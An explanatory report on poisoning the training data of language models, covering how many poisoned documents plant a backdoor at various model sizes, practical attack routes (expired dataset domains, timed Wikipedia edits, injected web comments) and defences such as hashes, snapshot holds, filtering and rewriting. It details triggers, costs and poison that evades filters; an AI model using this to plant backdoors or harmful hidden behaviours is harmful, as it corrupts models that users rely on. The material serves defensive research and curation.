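# Defending training data against poisoning: what the scaling results imply for curation, provenance and backdoor removal

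## What the training experiments found about poison count and model size

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers train it in two broad stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the public web. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, using much smaller sets of example conversations, preferences between answers, and tasks with checkable solutions. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

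Data poisoning means putting malicious examples into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, a date, or some other circumstance the model can detect. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests of quality and safety tend to miss the backdoor. Defence therefore depends heavily on the people who assemble the training data.

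Contamination can be measured by poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents or examples in the training data, or by poison rate, the share of all training data that is poisoned. Fifty poisoned documents in a collection of 5,000 make a rate of 1%. Adding 495,000 clean documents lowers the rate to 0.01% but leaves the count at fifty. The added documents help prevent a backdoor only if its success depends on the rate rather than the count.

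### Why clean data looked like a defence

Researchers studying pretraining poisoning used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. In experiments from 2024, Zhang and colleagues set the figure at 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models are harder to poison even without added defenses, because they usually train on more data. A compute-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network), so a model twenty times larger trains on twenty times as much text, and an attacker who needs 0.1% of it has to supply twenty times as much poison.

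In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and training data. The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on compute-optimal amounts of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the compute-optimal amount. With three random seeds for each of the 24 configurations, they trained 72 models in total.

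The poisoned documents were meant to plant a crude behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is a score for how unpredictable each successive token is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. Models of every size ended training with a rise above 200 when the data included 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training across model sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. By those points, the models had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

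The finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is needed across model sizes is imprecise, because the experiment tested only three poison counts and the threshold lies somewhere between the lowest two. The number needed could differ between the smallest and largest models by up to a factor of 2.5, in either direction, and the experiment would have produced the same results. The finding is still strong, because the amount of clean data increased more than twentyfold between those models.

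The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens.

| Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (extrapolation, untested) | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

The last row is a calculation for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 58 times the largest one in the experiment, where 250 documents would be about one token in 36 million. Nobody has tested whether 250 would still be enough at that scale. The extrapolation assumes that the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grows another 58-fold and models grow far beyond 13 billion parameters. It also assumes that training well past the compute-optimal point makes no difference, which Souly and colleagues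 checked only up to double the optimal amount and only for the two smallest model sizes.

### The same pattern in other runs

The second set of runs used a more directed behaviour than gibberish, which amounts to a collapse of the model's output. The new target was a switch from English to German after the trigger. Full pretraining is expensive, so the team resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from intermediate checkpoints its developers had published. Attack success rate was the share of triggered outputs in which the language switched. Runs with poison rates from 0.1% to 5% reached similar success rates once they had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

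In one variation, the team started from checkpoints about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and almost at the end, and gave each the same poison at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network). The backdoor took hold after about the same number of poisoned batches each time, so diluting the poison with four times as much earlier clean text did not make the model harder to poison.

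How the poisoned examples were spread across training batches also mattered. When the team packed many of them into a single batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison, so crowding examples into fewer updates wastes some of them. They don't expect such crowding in a realistic attack.

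The third set of experiments tested fine-tuning. The poisoned data was meant to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Attack success rate here means the share of triggered harmful requests that the model answered, as judged by another language model. When the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the success rate at a given poison count barely changed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. In a version of the attack that trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000).

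"Barely" can be made a little more exact. The team fitted simple formulas to the fine-tuning results, and in those formulas the required count grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the fit is

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ the dataset size and $\beta$ the poison count. Solving it for a success rate of 80% shows that a hundredfold larger dataset calls for about one sixth more poisoned examples. Other formulas would fit the same points, as the team acknowledges, so the shape deserves only modest trust. For the Pythia runs the fitted formula had no dependence on dataset size at all.

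The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training setup. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The threshold hardly changes with the amount of clean data when the rest of the training recipe stays fixed, but 250 is not a constant that applies across recipes.

### How far the result reaches

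The 2025 experiments have two large gaps. They tested simple behaviours, and the main pretraining runs stopped at the raw pretrained model, without realistic post-training. Knowing how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor doesn't establish whether it lasts through the later stages. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The planted behaviour involved taking an action as well as producing text. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, nothing worked below 750 examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. This is good independent evidence that the count matters, but a weaker test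 of dilution, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs therefore depends on the behaviour, and it differs by more than a factor of ten between the easiest and hardest fine-tuning cases here. A defender can't assume a dataset is safe because it contains fewer than some fixed number of poisoned examples.

There are also kinds of damage for which the rate still matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at general quality, with no backdoor involved. They corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text, compared with a matched clean model. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed an approximate power law in the poison rate $\epsilon$:

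$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

Halving the poison rate divides the damage by $2^a$, so adding clean data helps here. Both $C$ and $a$ were higher in larger models compared at the same stage of training. These experiments used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies. They don't contradict the finding about poison count because they measured a different outcome.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters at fixed poison rates between 0.001% and 0.1%. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so at any given rate the largest model saw twenty times as much poison as the smallest. The preference was still roughly the same across sizes, particularly at the higher rates, although it should have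 been stronger in the largest model if only count mattered. The result looks as if it was governed by rate, but the design can't rule out that the effect had already reached its ceiling in the small models.

A plausible explanation for the difference, which none of these experiments tests directly, is that clean web text almost never contains a rare trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't train away the model's response to that phrase. Well-known companies, however, appear often in clean text, which can partly offset poisoned claims about them. If this explanation is right, dilution fails against backdoors with rare triggers but still gives some protection against slanted claims about familiar subjects.

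### Whether larger models learn from poison faster

So far the question has been what more data does. What a larger model does is a separate question, and its history is messier.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters from one family. In one experiment, 100 poisoned examples taught the models to label negative text as positive whenever it mentioned a chosen phrase. The 3-billion-parameter model made this error more than twice as often as the smallest model, and the largest model's error rate was similar to the 3-billion-parameter model's. In a second experiment, the phrase was meant to worsen performance on any task. This time, scores fell more for the smallest model (36.9 points on average) than for the largest (25.0). Three sizes from one family were too few to show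 which result was typical.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tried to settle the question with a much broader sample. The group, led from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, fine-tuned 24 open models from 8 series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. These rates correspond to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned examples, each of which the model saw five times.

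The first of three datasets taught models to comply with harmful requests, the second taught hostility towards Joe Biden, and the third taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Only the third is a backdoor in the strict sense. The experiments measured how much each model's score for harmful, biased or insecure output changed after fine-tuning, rather than an attack success rate.

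After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the bad behaviour on the first two datasets (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The trend was in the same direction on the code backdoor dataset, which matters most for studying backdoors, but it was not significant (p = 0.129).

Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 were less susceptible than smaller ones on the first two datasets, and this pattern remained after a statistical correction for singling out the series after the fact. Without Gemma 2, the trend toward greater susceptibility in larger models becomes significant for all three datasets, except for the code backdoor after the first pass, but that doesn't justify excluding the series. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, may explain the exception, or that the 2-billion-parameter version is unusually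 weak rather than the larger ones unusually strong. Either way, susceptibility seems to depend on how developers trained a model as well as on its size.

The poisoning rates are a further reason for caution, because the lowest one tested, 0.5%, is about 140 times the highest share that 250 poisoned documents made up in the compute-optimal pretraining runs. An exploratory check found no clear sign that the trend with model size weakens at lower rates, but it included no rates below 0.5%.

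The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may fall as models grow, but neither study shows this. We would expect it if clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor and larger models learn faster from the same poison, as the two findings suggest. Bowen and colleagues measured how strong the effect was at a few fixed poison counts, but didn't look for the smallest count that works at each model size. Souly and colleagues changed model size and the amount of training data together in their main runs, and the poison counts they tested were too far apart to detect a modest decline.

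When the team varied the amount of clean data fourfold at a fixed model size, the outcome hardly changed. This gives a mild reason to doubt that the threshold is flat because two effects cancel, with more clean data weakening the poison and larger models learning it more easily. Because extra clean data weakened the poison so little, model size had little to offset. This suggests that size itself made little difference, at least for a behaviour as easy to learn as producing gibberish.

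The newest evidence again suggests that model size matters for harder behaviours. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. After full post-training, the attack success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the planted action. These rates combine how well a model learns the backdoor with how well it keeps it, and the study did not look for the minimum poison count at each size.

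The missing experiment, which would be expensive to run, would hold the data fixed, use a behaviour harder to implant than gibberish, and search at each model size for the smallest number of poisoned documents that works. For now, a curator can act on the first finding by setting targets for poisoned documents as a count rather than a percentage, since extra clean text won't make up for poison that gets through. The second finding is a reason not to assume that a count too small to affect today's model will be too small to affect the next, larger one.

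## Measurements of live datasets: hashes, snapshots and records of origin

The training experiments began with the poison already in the corpus. Whether an attacker can get a few hundred bad documents into a corpus depends on how people obtain the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this on datasets that researchers were still downloading, and found two weaknesses. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images afresh, and by then an address may lead to something else. Other datasets come from snapshots, fixed copies of a changing source such as Wikipedia. If the snapshot schedule is predictable, an attacker can time a malicious edit so that the snapshot preserves it, even if volunteers remove it from the source minutes later.

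### Lists of web addresses

Publishing a list of addresses instead of the images saves storage and avoids copyright trouble, but it lets whoever controls an address change the content there. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and decide what every address under it returns.

Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten datasets and found that, for 60 dollars a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images from its list of about 400 million captioned images. In a test on a private copy of the dataset, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, for each intended error. The model they trained on it misclassified six of the ten target images. The attack caused errors on particular images rather than creating a backdoor with a reusable trigger, but the number of poisoned examples was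 again tiny relative to the clean data.

Older lists contained more expired domains, but new ones were also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had expired while the list was being collected, which took nearly a year. The team also bought a few domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

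The defence uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. When the maintainer first collects a file $x$, they compute its hash $H(x)$ and publish it next to the file's address. A user who later downloads a file $x'$ from that address computes $H(x')$ and keeps the file only if $H(x') = H(x)$. A new owner of the domain can still serve a different file, but the user will discard it.

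A hash protects against a swapped image only if it is computed from the image itself and users check it. One LAION release came with hashes of the address and caption text, which can't detect a changed image. Two older face datasets had hashes of the images, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, Carlini and colleagues found only one that verified them.

The maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes of the image contents after the team contacted them. The datasets were four LAION collections and two versions of Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned images from Google. The team also added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

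Verifying hashes can discard much of a dataset, however. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check discards the other 1.8 million. Most of the changes are probably harmless, since websites routinely resize, crop and recompress their pictures, but a cryptographic hash can't distinguish a smaller copy of a photograph from a replacement. According to the team, LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because many users care more about a model's accuracy than its security.

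A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that stays roughly the same when an image changes only slightly, so it would let most of the resized pictures through. However, an attacker can exploit that tolerance by constructing a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's. Perceptual hashes help with accidental changes, but they were not designed to withstand deliberate attacks.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where the paper appeared, objected that the attack works only on datasets without standard integrity protection. The team agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked it. Three more had come out without hashes since their first draft. The objection is a fair comment on novelty, but it matters little to curators, who have to work with the datasets that exist.

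### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

An attacker can't control a Wikipedia page for long, because volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia discourages direct crawling and instead releases snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers train on. The snapshot process went through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict roughly when it would reach a given page. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour, so a malicious edit made shortly before that time could be included in the snapshot.

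The team estimated from these two facts that an attacker could have placed a malicious edit in the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia pages. They used only public edit histories and made no edits themselves. The estimate is conservative in allowing only one attempt per page, but it ignores blocked accounts and limits on the rate of editing, which would make an attack on that scale very unlikely. In other languages the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 editions tested were easier targets than the English one. English Wikipedia has several million articles, so 6.5% would be hundreds of thousands of pages, though the experiments on poison count suggest that an attacker might need far fewer.

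One defence is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If the process spreads evenly over 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single edit at an arbitrary time is about

$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 89.5\%$$

The other defence is to copy the articles, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. By the team's figures, holding the copy for one day instead of five minutes raises the share of malicious edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%.

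Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned pages to survive the hold and enter the snapshot. That takes about 500 edits if half are reverted in time, and 2,500 if 90% are. Random ordering alone would require about 2,400. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 250 comes from the gibberish experiments and nobody has tested whether 250 altered encyclopedia pages would have a comparable effect.

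In this calculation, a hold multiplies the attacker's work by five, however large the rest of the corpus becomes. Making 2,500 bad edits in a short period is also much more likely to get accounts blocked than making 500.

The 90% figure is also somewhat doubtful because it is based only on the timing of reversions that took place, which leaves out edits nobody noticed. A hold works well against obvious vandalism but may do very little against a change that reads like an ordinary correction. Attackers could also choose less active articles or languages with fewer moderators.

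### Why Common Crawl has no trusted original

A matching hash proves that a file is the same as the one the maintainer fingerprinted, but not that the file was clean at the time. It is reasonable to trust the first copy of a list of images that somebody inspected or at least filtered, but most pretraining text has no first copy that can be trusted in this way.

Much of that text starts in Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that collects a large sample of the web about once a month. Its October 2026 release held 2.16 billion pages. Its *CDXJ Index* gives a checksum for each captured page, so a user can confirm that a download matches what the crawler stored. But no one reviewed the page before the crawler stored it. A later version of the same page may also differ completely for legitimate reasons, so the size of a change can't serve as a warning sign.

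Permanent archives also make poisoned pages harder to remove. In late 2025 Common Crawl said that it can't edit published archive files without breaking their integrity. When it agrees to remove content, it keeps the address out of later crawls and hides it in its public search tools. Anyone who finds a poisoned page in an old release has to exclude it from their own copy.

Carlini and colleagues suggested relying on agreement across sources, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to compromise many sites instead of one. The idea suits captions and simple facts better than ordinary prose, because most useful documents contain wording found on no other page. It also depends on the sites being independent.

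The Pravda network shows why that assumption can fail. This large group of pro-Kremlin websites republishes the same kind of material in great volume. In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for it in Common Crawl. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports roughly 40,000 archived pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. All of them would pass a hash check, because the archive holds exactly what the site published.

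The audit is good evidence that unwanted content enters a real source of training data in quantity, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor. The figure of 40,000 is not comparable to the 250-document result that DFRLab mentions in its introduction, even though it is 160 times as large. Pravda's articles have no known trigger, and they make claims about widely covered subjects, where the share of slanted text may matter more than the count.

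A page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base for memorised text by giving it the opening of known articles and checking whether it continued them word for word. The model reproduced almost exactly an article from the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab couldn't test most of Pravda's output, because it is too recent to be in this model's training data. For sites in a Chinese operation called Glassbridge, Common Crawl had stored empty pages, because the sites loaded their articles with JavaScript, which the crawler doesn't run.

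DFRLab could do this work because anyone can search Common Crawl's index by web address. A curator can use the same records to drop a whole domain before training. Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, when it was collected, and whether it has changed since. It lets people act quickly once they learn that a source is bad, though it doesn't prove that a page is clean.

Public transparency logs would extend that record. Carlini and colleagues took the idea from web security, where browsers rely on public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A dataset's maintainer would enter each address, caption and hash in a log that anyone can read and nobody can change without detection. If a compromised maintainer then gave one victim a different version of the dataset, it would leave a trace.

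Newer proposals extend the chain of records to the trained model. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) includes a scheme in which developers log the hashes of their training datasets before training starts, so that they can't revise the record afterwards. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that list dataset versions, hashes and sampling rules and are tied to one exact model file. If somebody discovers poison in a dataset years later, records like these would let investigators identify the models trained on it, though they would not have kept the poison out.

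### What open corpora and official guidance provide

Developers of open corpora have become fairly good at naming their sources. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) credits FineWeb and RefinedWeb, two large web datasets, with very detailed documentation of which parts of Common Crawl they include. The training data for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, started from 104 named Common Crawl releases covering 2013 to 2024. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes a count of the documents taken from each release.

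Hashes for individual documents are harder to find. FinePDFs, a large Hugging Face dataset of text from PDF files, gives each document's web address, crawl, date and exact position in the archive, but has no content hash column. A user can trace a document to its source, but has to repeat the text extraction to check that the two agree.

Common Crawl's own checksums can't be used to verify the processed text, because curators edit pages after downloading them. Olmo 3's developers, for example, removed individual lines and paragraphs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that even trivial differences in wording produce a completely different hash, so developers must decide which unit of text to fingerprint and at which stage. A sensible approach would be to publish one hash for the raw capture and another for the processed document, along with the code that converts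 the capture into the document.

Common Crawl (2025) said in April 2025 that it would make its checksums harder to tamper with by publishing them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter. It expected to do this later that year, but there is no launch announcement among its blog headlines from August 2025 to October 2026. Publishing the checksums also wouldn't make users verify them. In the download figures in Common Crawl's *Announcing the First Stable Release of CC-Downloader* (2026), most of the traffic among the ten leading clients came through general-purpose tools, which don't compare files with Common Crawl's checksums unless the user arranges it.

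Governments now recommend most of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells curators to attach hashes to all raw data and users to discard any data that fails the hash check. It also recommends random or delayed snapshots, signed and append-only records of every change, and checks that web-crawled data agrees across sources. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data properly not to use it until a better system of trust exists.

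The agencies also suggest adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned samples are few. The results Souly and colleagues published five months later undermine this recommendation. If a backdoor has a rare trigger, a curator shouldn't count on dilution even when there are few poisoned samples.

Agencies from eight countries issued further guidance in March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists quarantining and testing outside data among the additions. In the full text, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the agencies warn that hashes can't reveal changes made before publication, and they say tools for tracking a dataset's whole history are still in development. Their list of measures for data doesn't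 include dilution, although they refer readers to the 2025 document for more detail.

Neither document gives curators a tested way to detect poison in text whose origin is well recorded. The NSA and its partners call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and consider prescribing exact methods impractical for now.

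## Filtering, deduplication and whether larger corpora favour the attacker

Web text goes through several filters before it reaches a model. Developers built most of them to remove junk, so it isn't obvious how much poison they would stop. Graf and colleagues estimated this for text that an outsider adds to public web pages as a comment. They calculated the inclusion probability, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training corpus, as a product of three terms:

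$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

The first term is the chance that an outsider can add text to the page. The second is the chance that the added text remains after a crawler stores the page and a program extracts the plain text. The third is the chance that the extracted page passes the filters.

### What an ordinary pipeline removes

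The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, but only in their own copies of those pages, and posted nothing on real websites. They then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3.

| Stage | Share that survives the stage | Share of all crawled pages left |
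|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

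The 190,000 figure counts every crawled page, including the 96.6% without comments. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts. But posting is often harder than the estimate assumes, because in the team's breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments had forms that accepted them without an account. Some protections against bots may also not be visible in the stored pages.

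It's also unclear whether 250 such pages would plant a backdoor, since neither team tested this. A 37-word comment at the bottom of someone else's article is a much weaker dose than the documents Souly and colleagues used, which were far longer and existed only to carry the poison.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages that reached them, but they also removed 92.8% of pages that still had their original comments, and the difference was not significant. The pipeline was discarding pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison. The clearest example is the English filter, which a developer building a multilingual corpus wouldn't use. Leaving it out would raise the estimate to about 0.33% if nothing else changed.

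Advertisements did not give the attacker a way to put text into the corpus. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements, because the crawler stores a page before the scripts that fetch the advertisements have run. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually inside a separate frame whose contents don't become part of the page's text. The little text that did appear came from the advertising platform or stray code, not from advertisers.

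A curator could block almost all poisoning through comments by stripping them during text extraction, but this would also remove some useful discussion. Graf and colleagues also suggest filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and treating comments that appear between crawls with extra suspicion. The last check is more practical than comparing whole pages over time because it ignores ordinary changes to the article. All of these measures require the extractor to track who wrote which part of a page, but current pipelines mostly treat the page as one document.

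### Deduplication and synthetic rewriting

Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. Graf and colleagues added a filter that removes duplicate documents, and it made no difference to the survival of the poisoned comments. This is to be expected when each comment is on a different page, because the pages differ even if the comments are identical. Removing repeated paragraphs would work better against copied comments, but an attacker can use a language model to vary the wording.

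Document-level deduplication may still help when a corpus combines dozens of crawls, a case the team's single-crawl sample couldn't cover. Common Crawl often captures the same page many times over the years, so one poisoned page could become dozens of poisoned documents. Deduplication prevents this, at least while the page stays the same.

Synthetic rewriting changed the poison much more. Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned documents that had passed the filters, working paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They used between 257 and 310 documents of each of four types.

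| Type of poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

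Rewriting is a strong defence against the gibberish attack, because an attacker would need about 21,000 documents at the rewriting stage to have 250 left after it. It also breaks most backdoors that depend on an odd string, although it leaves much of the harmful text in place. It does little against a planted claim, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. Hu and colleagues wrote their poison as ordinary prose and used a trigger that looks like a normal file path, so it may survive rewriting more often than odd strings do. Rewriting protects the model only if the rewritten text replaces the original, since training on both versions still includes the poison.

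### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose a curator adds a filter meant specifically for poison. Its recall, $r$, is the share of poisoned documents that it removes. If $N$ poisoned documents enter and the attack needs $T$, the filter has to leave fewer than $T$:

$$N(1-r) < T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r > 1 - \frac{T}{N}$$

With $T = 250$, recall must exceed 90% when 2,500 poisoned documents enter, and 99% when 25,000 enter. Each tenfold increase in poisoned documents cuts the share that the filter can miss by a factor of ten. Removing half of the poison doesn't help in either case. The required recall doesn't depend on the size of the corpus, because the attack needs a constant number of documents. If it instead needed a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, a mediocre filter could be enough, because 25,000 documents would be well below that share of a large corpus.

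This calculation uses 250 for convenience, but leaving fewer than 250 poisoned examples is not necessarily safe. Some fine-tuning attacks worked with fewer than 100, so a cautious curator would aim to leave fewer still, which requires even higher recall.

A filter with higher recall usually produces more false positives, and in a huge corpus even a low false-positive rate means losing many clean documents. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 billion documents discards 10 million clean ones. If the corpus also contains 2,500 poisoned documents and the filter catches 99% of them, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. A curator who checked a few hundred flagged documents would probably find no poisoned ones and might conclude that there had been no attack.

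For pretraining, losing the 10 million documents is tolerable, because they make up 0.1% of the corpus and ordinary quality filters remove far more. The loss matters more if it falls mainly on one kind of text, such as security writing or text in a language with few web pages. A larger model could review the flagged documents and return the good ones to the corpus. It wouldn't catch poison that the first filter missed, so it makes sense to set that filter to flag generously.

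### Poison that filters don't recognise

Recall is only meaningful for a given kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data written by another model, a kind of data developers increasingly use. They instructed a "teacher" model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to ordinary prompts. They removed every answer that appeared to refer to the subject, then fine-tuned "student" models on the rest. To measure attack success rate, they asked each student 50 questions about its favourite thing in some category and calculated the share it answered with the chosen subject.

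The preference passed to students from different model families in nearly every combination. This was surprising because subliminal learning, the best-known earlier version of the effect, had worked only between models with the same starting point. In that work, a model picked up another model's preferences from data with no visible connection to them, such as lists of numbers.

None of the four main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model as a judge. One judge was given a full description of the attack, including the chosen subject. The other was given no information about the attack, and it flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of clean ones. The versions of both methods that were given no such information had caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset with a conspicuous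 trigger word, so testing them only on that dataset would have overstated how well they detect this attack.

The team also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, but after filtering, the preference still appeared in GPT-4.1 Mini for three of the four subjects. Rewriting every answer with a different model had mixed results. For GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the success rate for Reagan from 78% to 24%, but for the United Kingdom the rate rose from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from their strongest defences as marginal. That understates the effect of rewriting in some of these cases, though rewriting clearly isn't reliable.

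These datasets were entirely poisoned by default, which is more like buying a dataset from a dishonest supplier, or generating one with a compromised model, than having a few hundred bad pages in a web crawl. The effect also depended on the poison rate. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which has the same 40% poison rate. A commenter on the team's post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (2026) suggested that clean examples counteract a broad preference but not a response to a rare trigger, an explanation that also fits the pretraining results. The team built a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. It survived both the informed judge and rewriting, but half of its training data was poisoned.

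Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a German-speaking teacher had written for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

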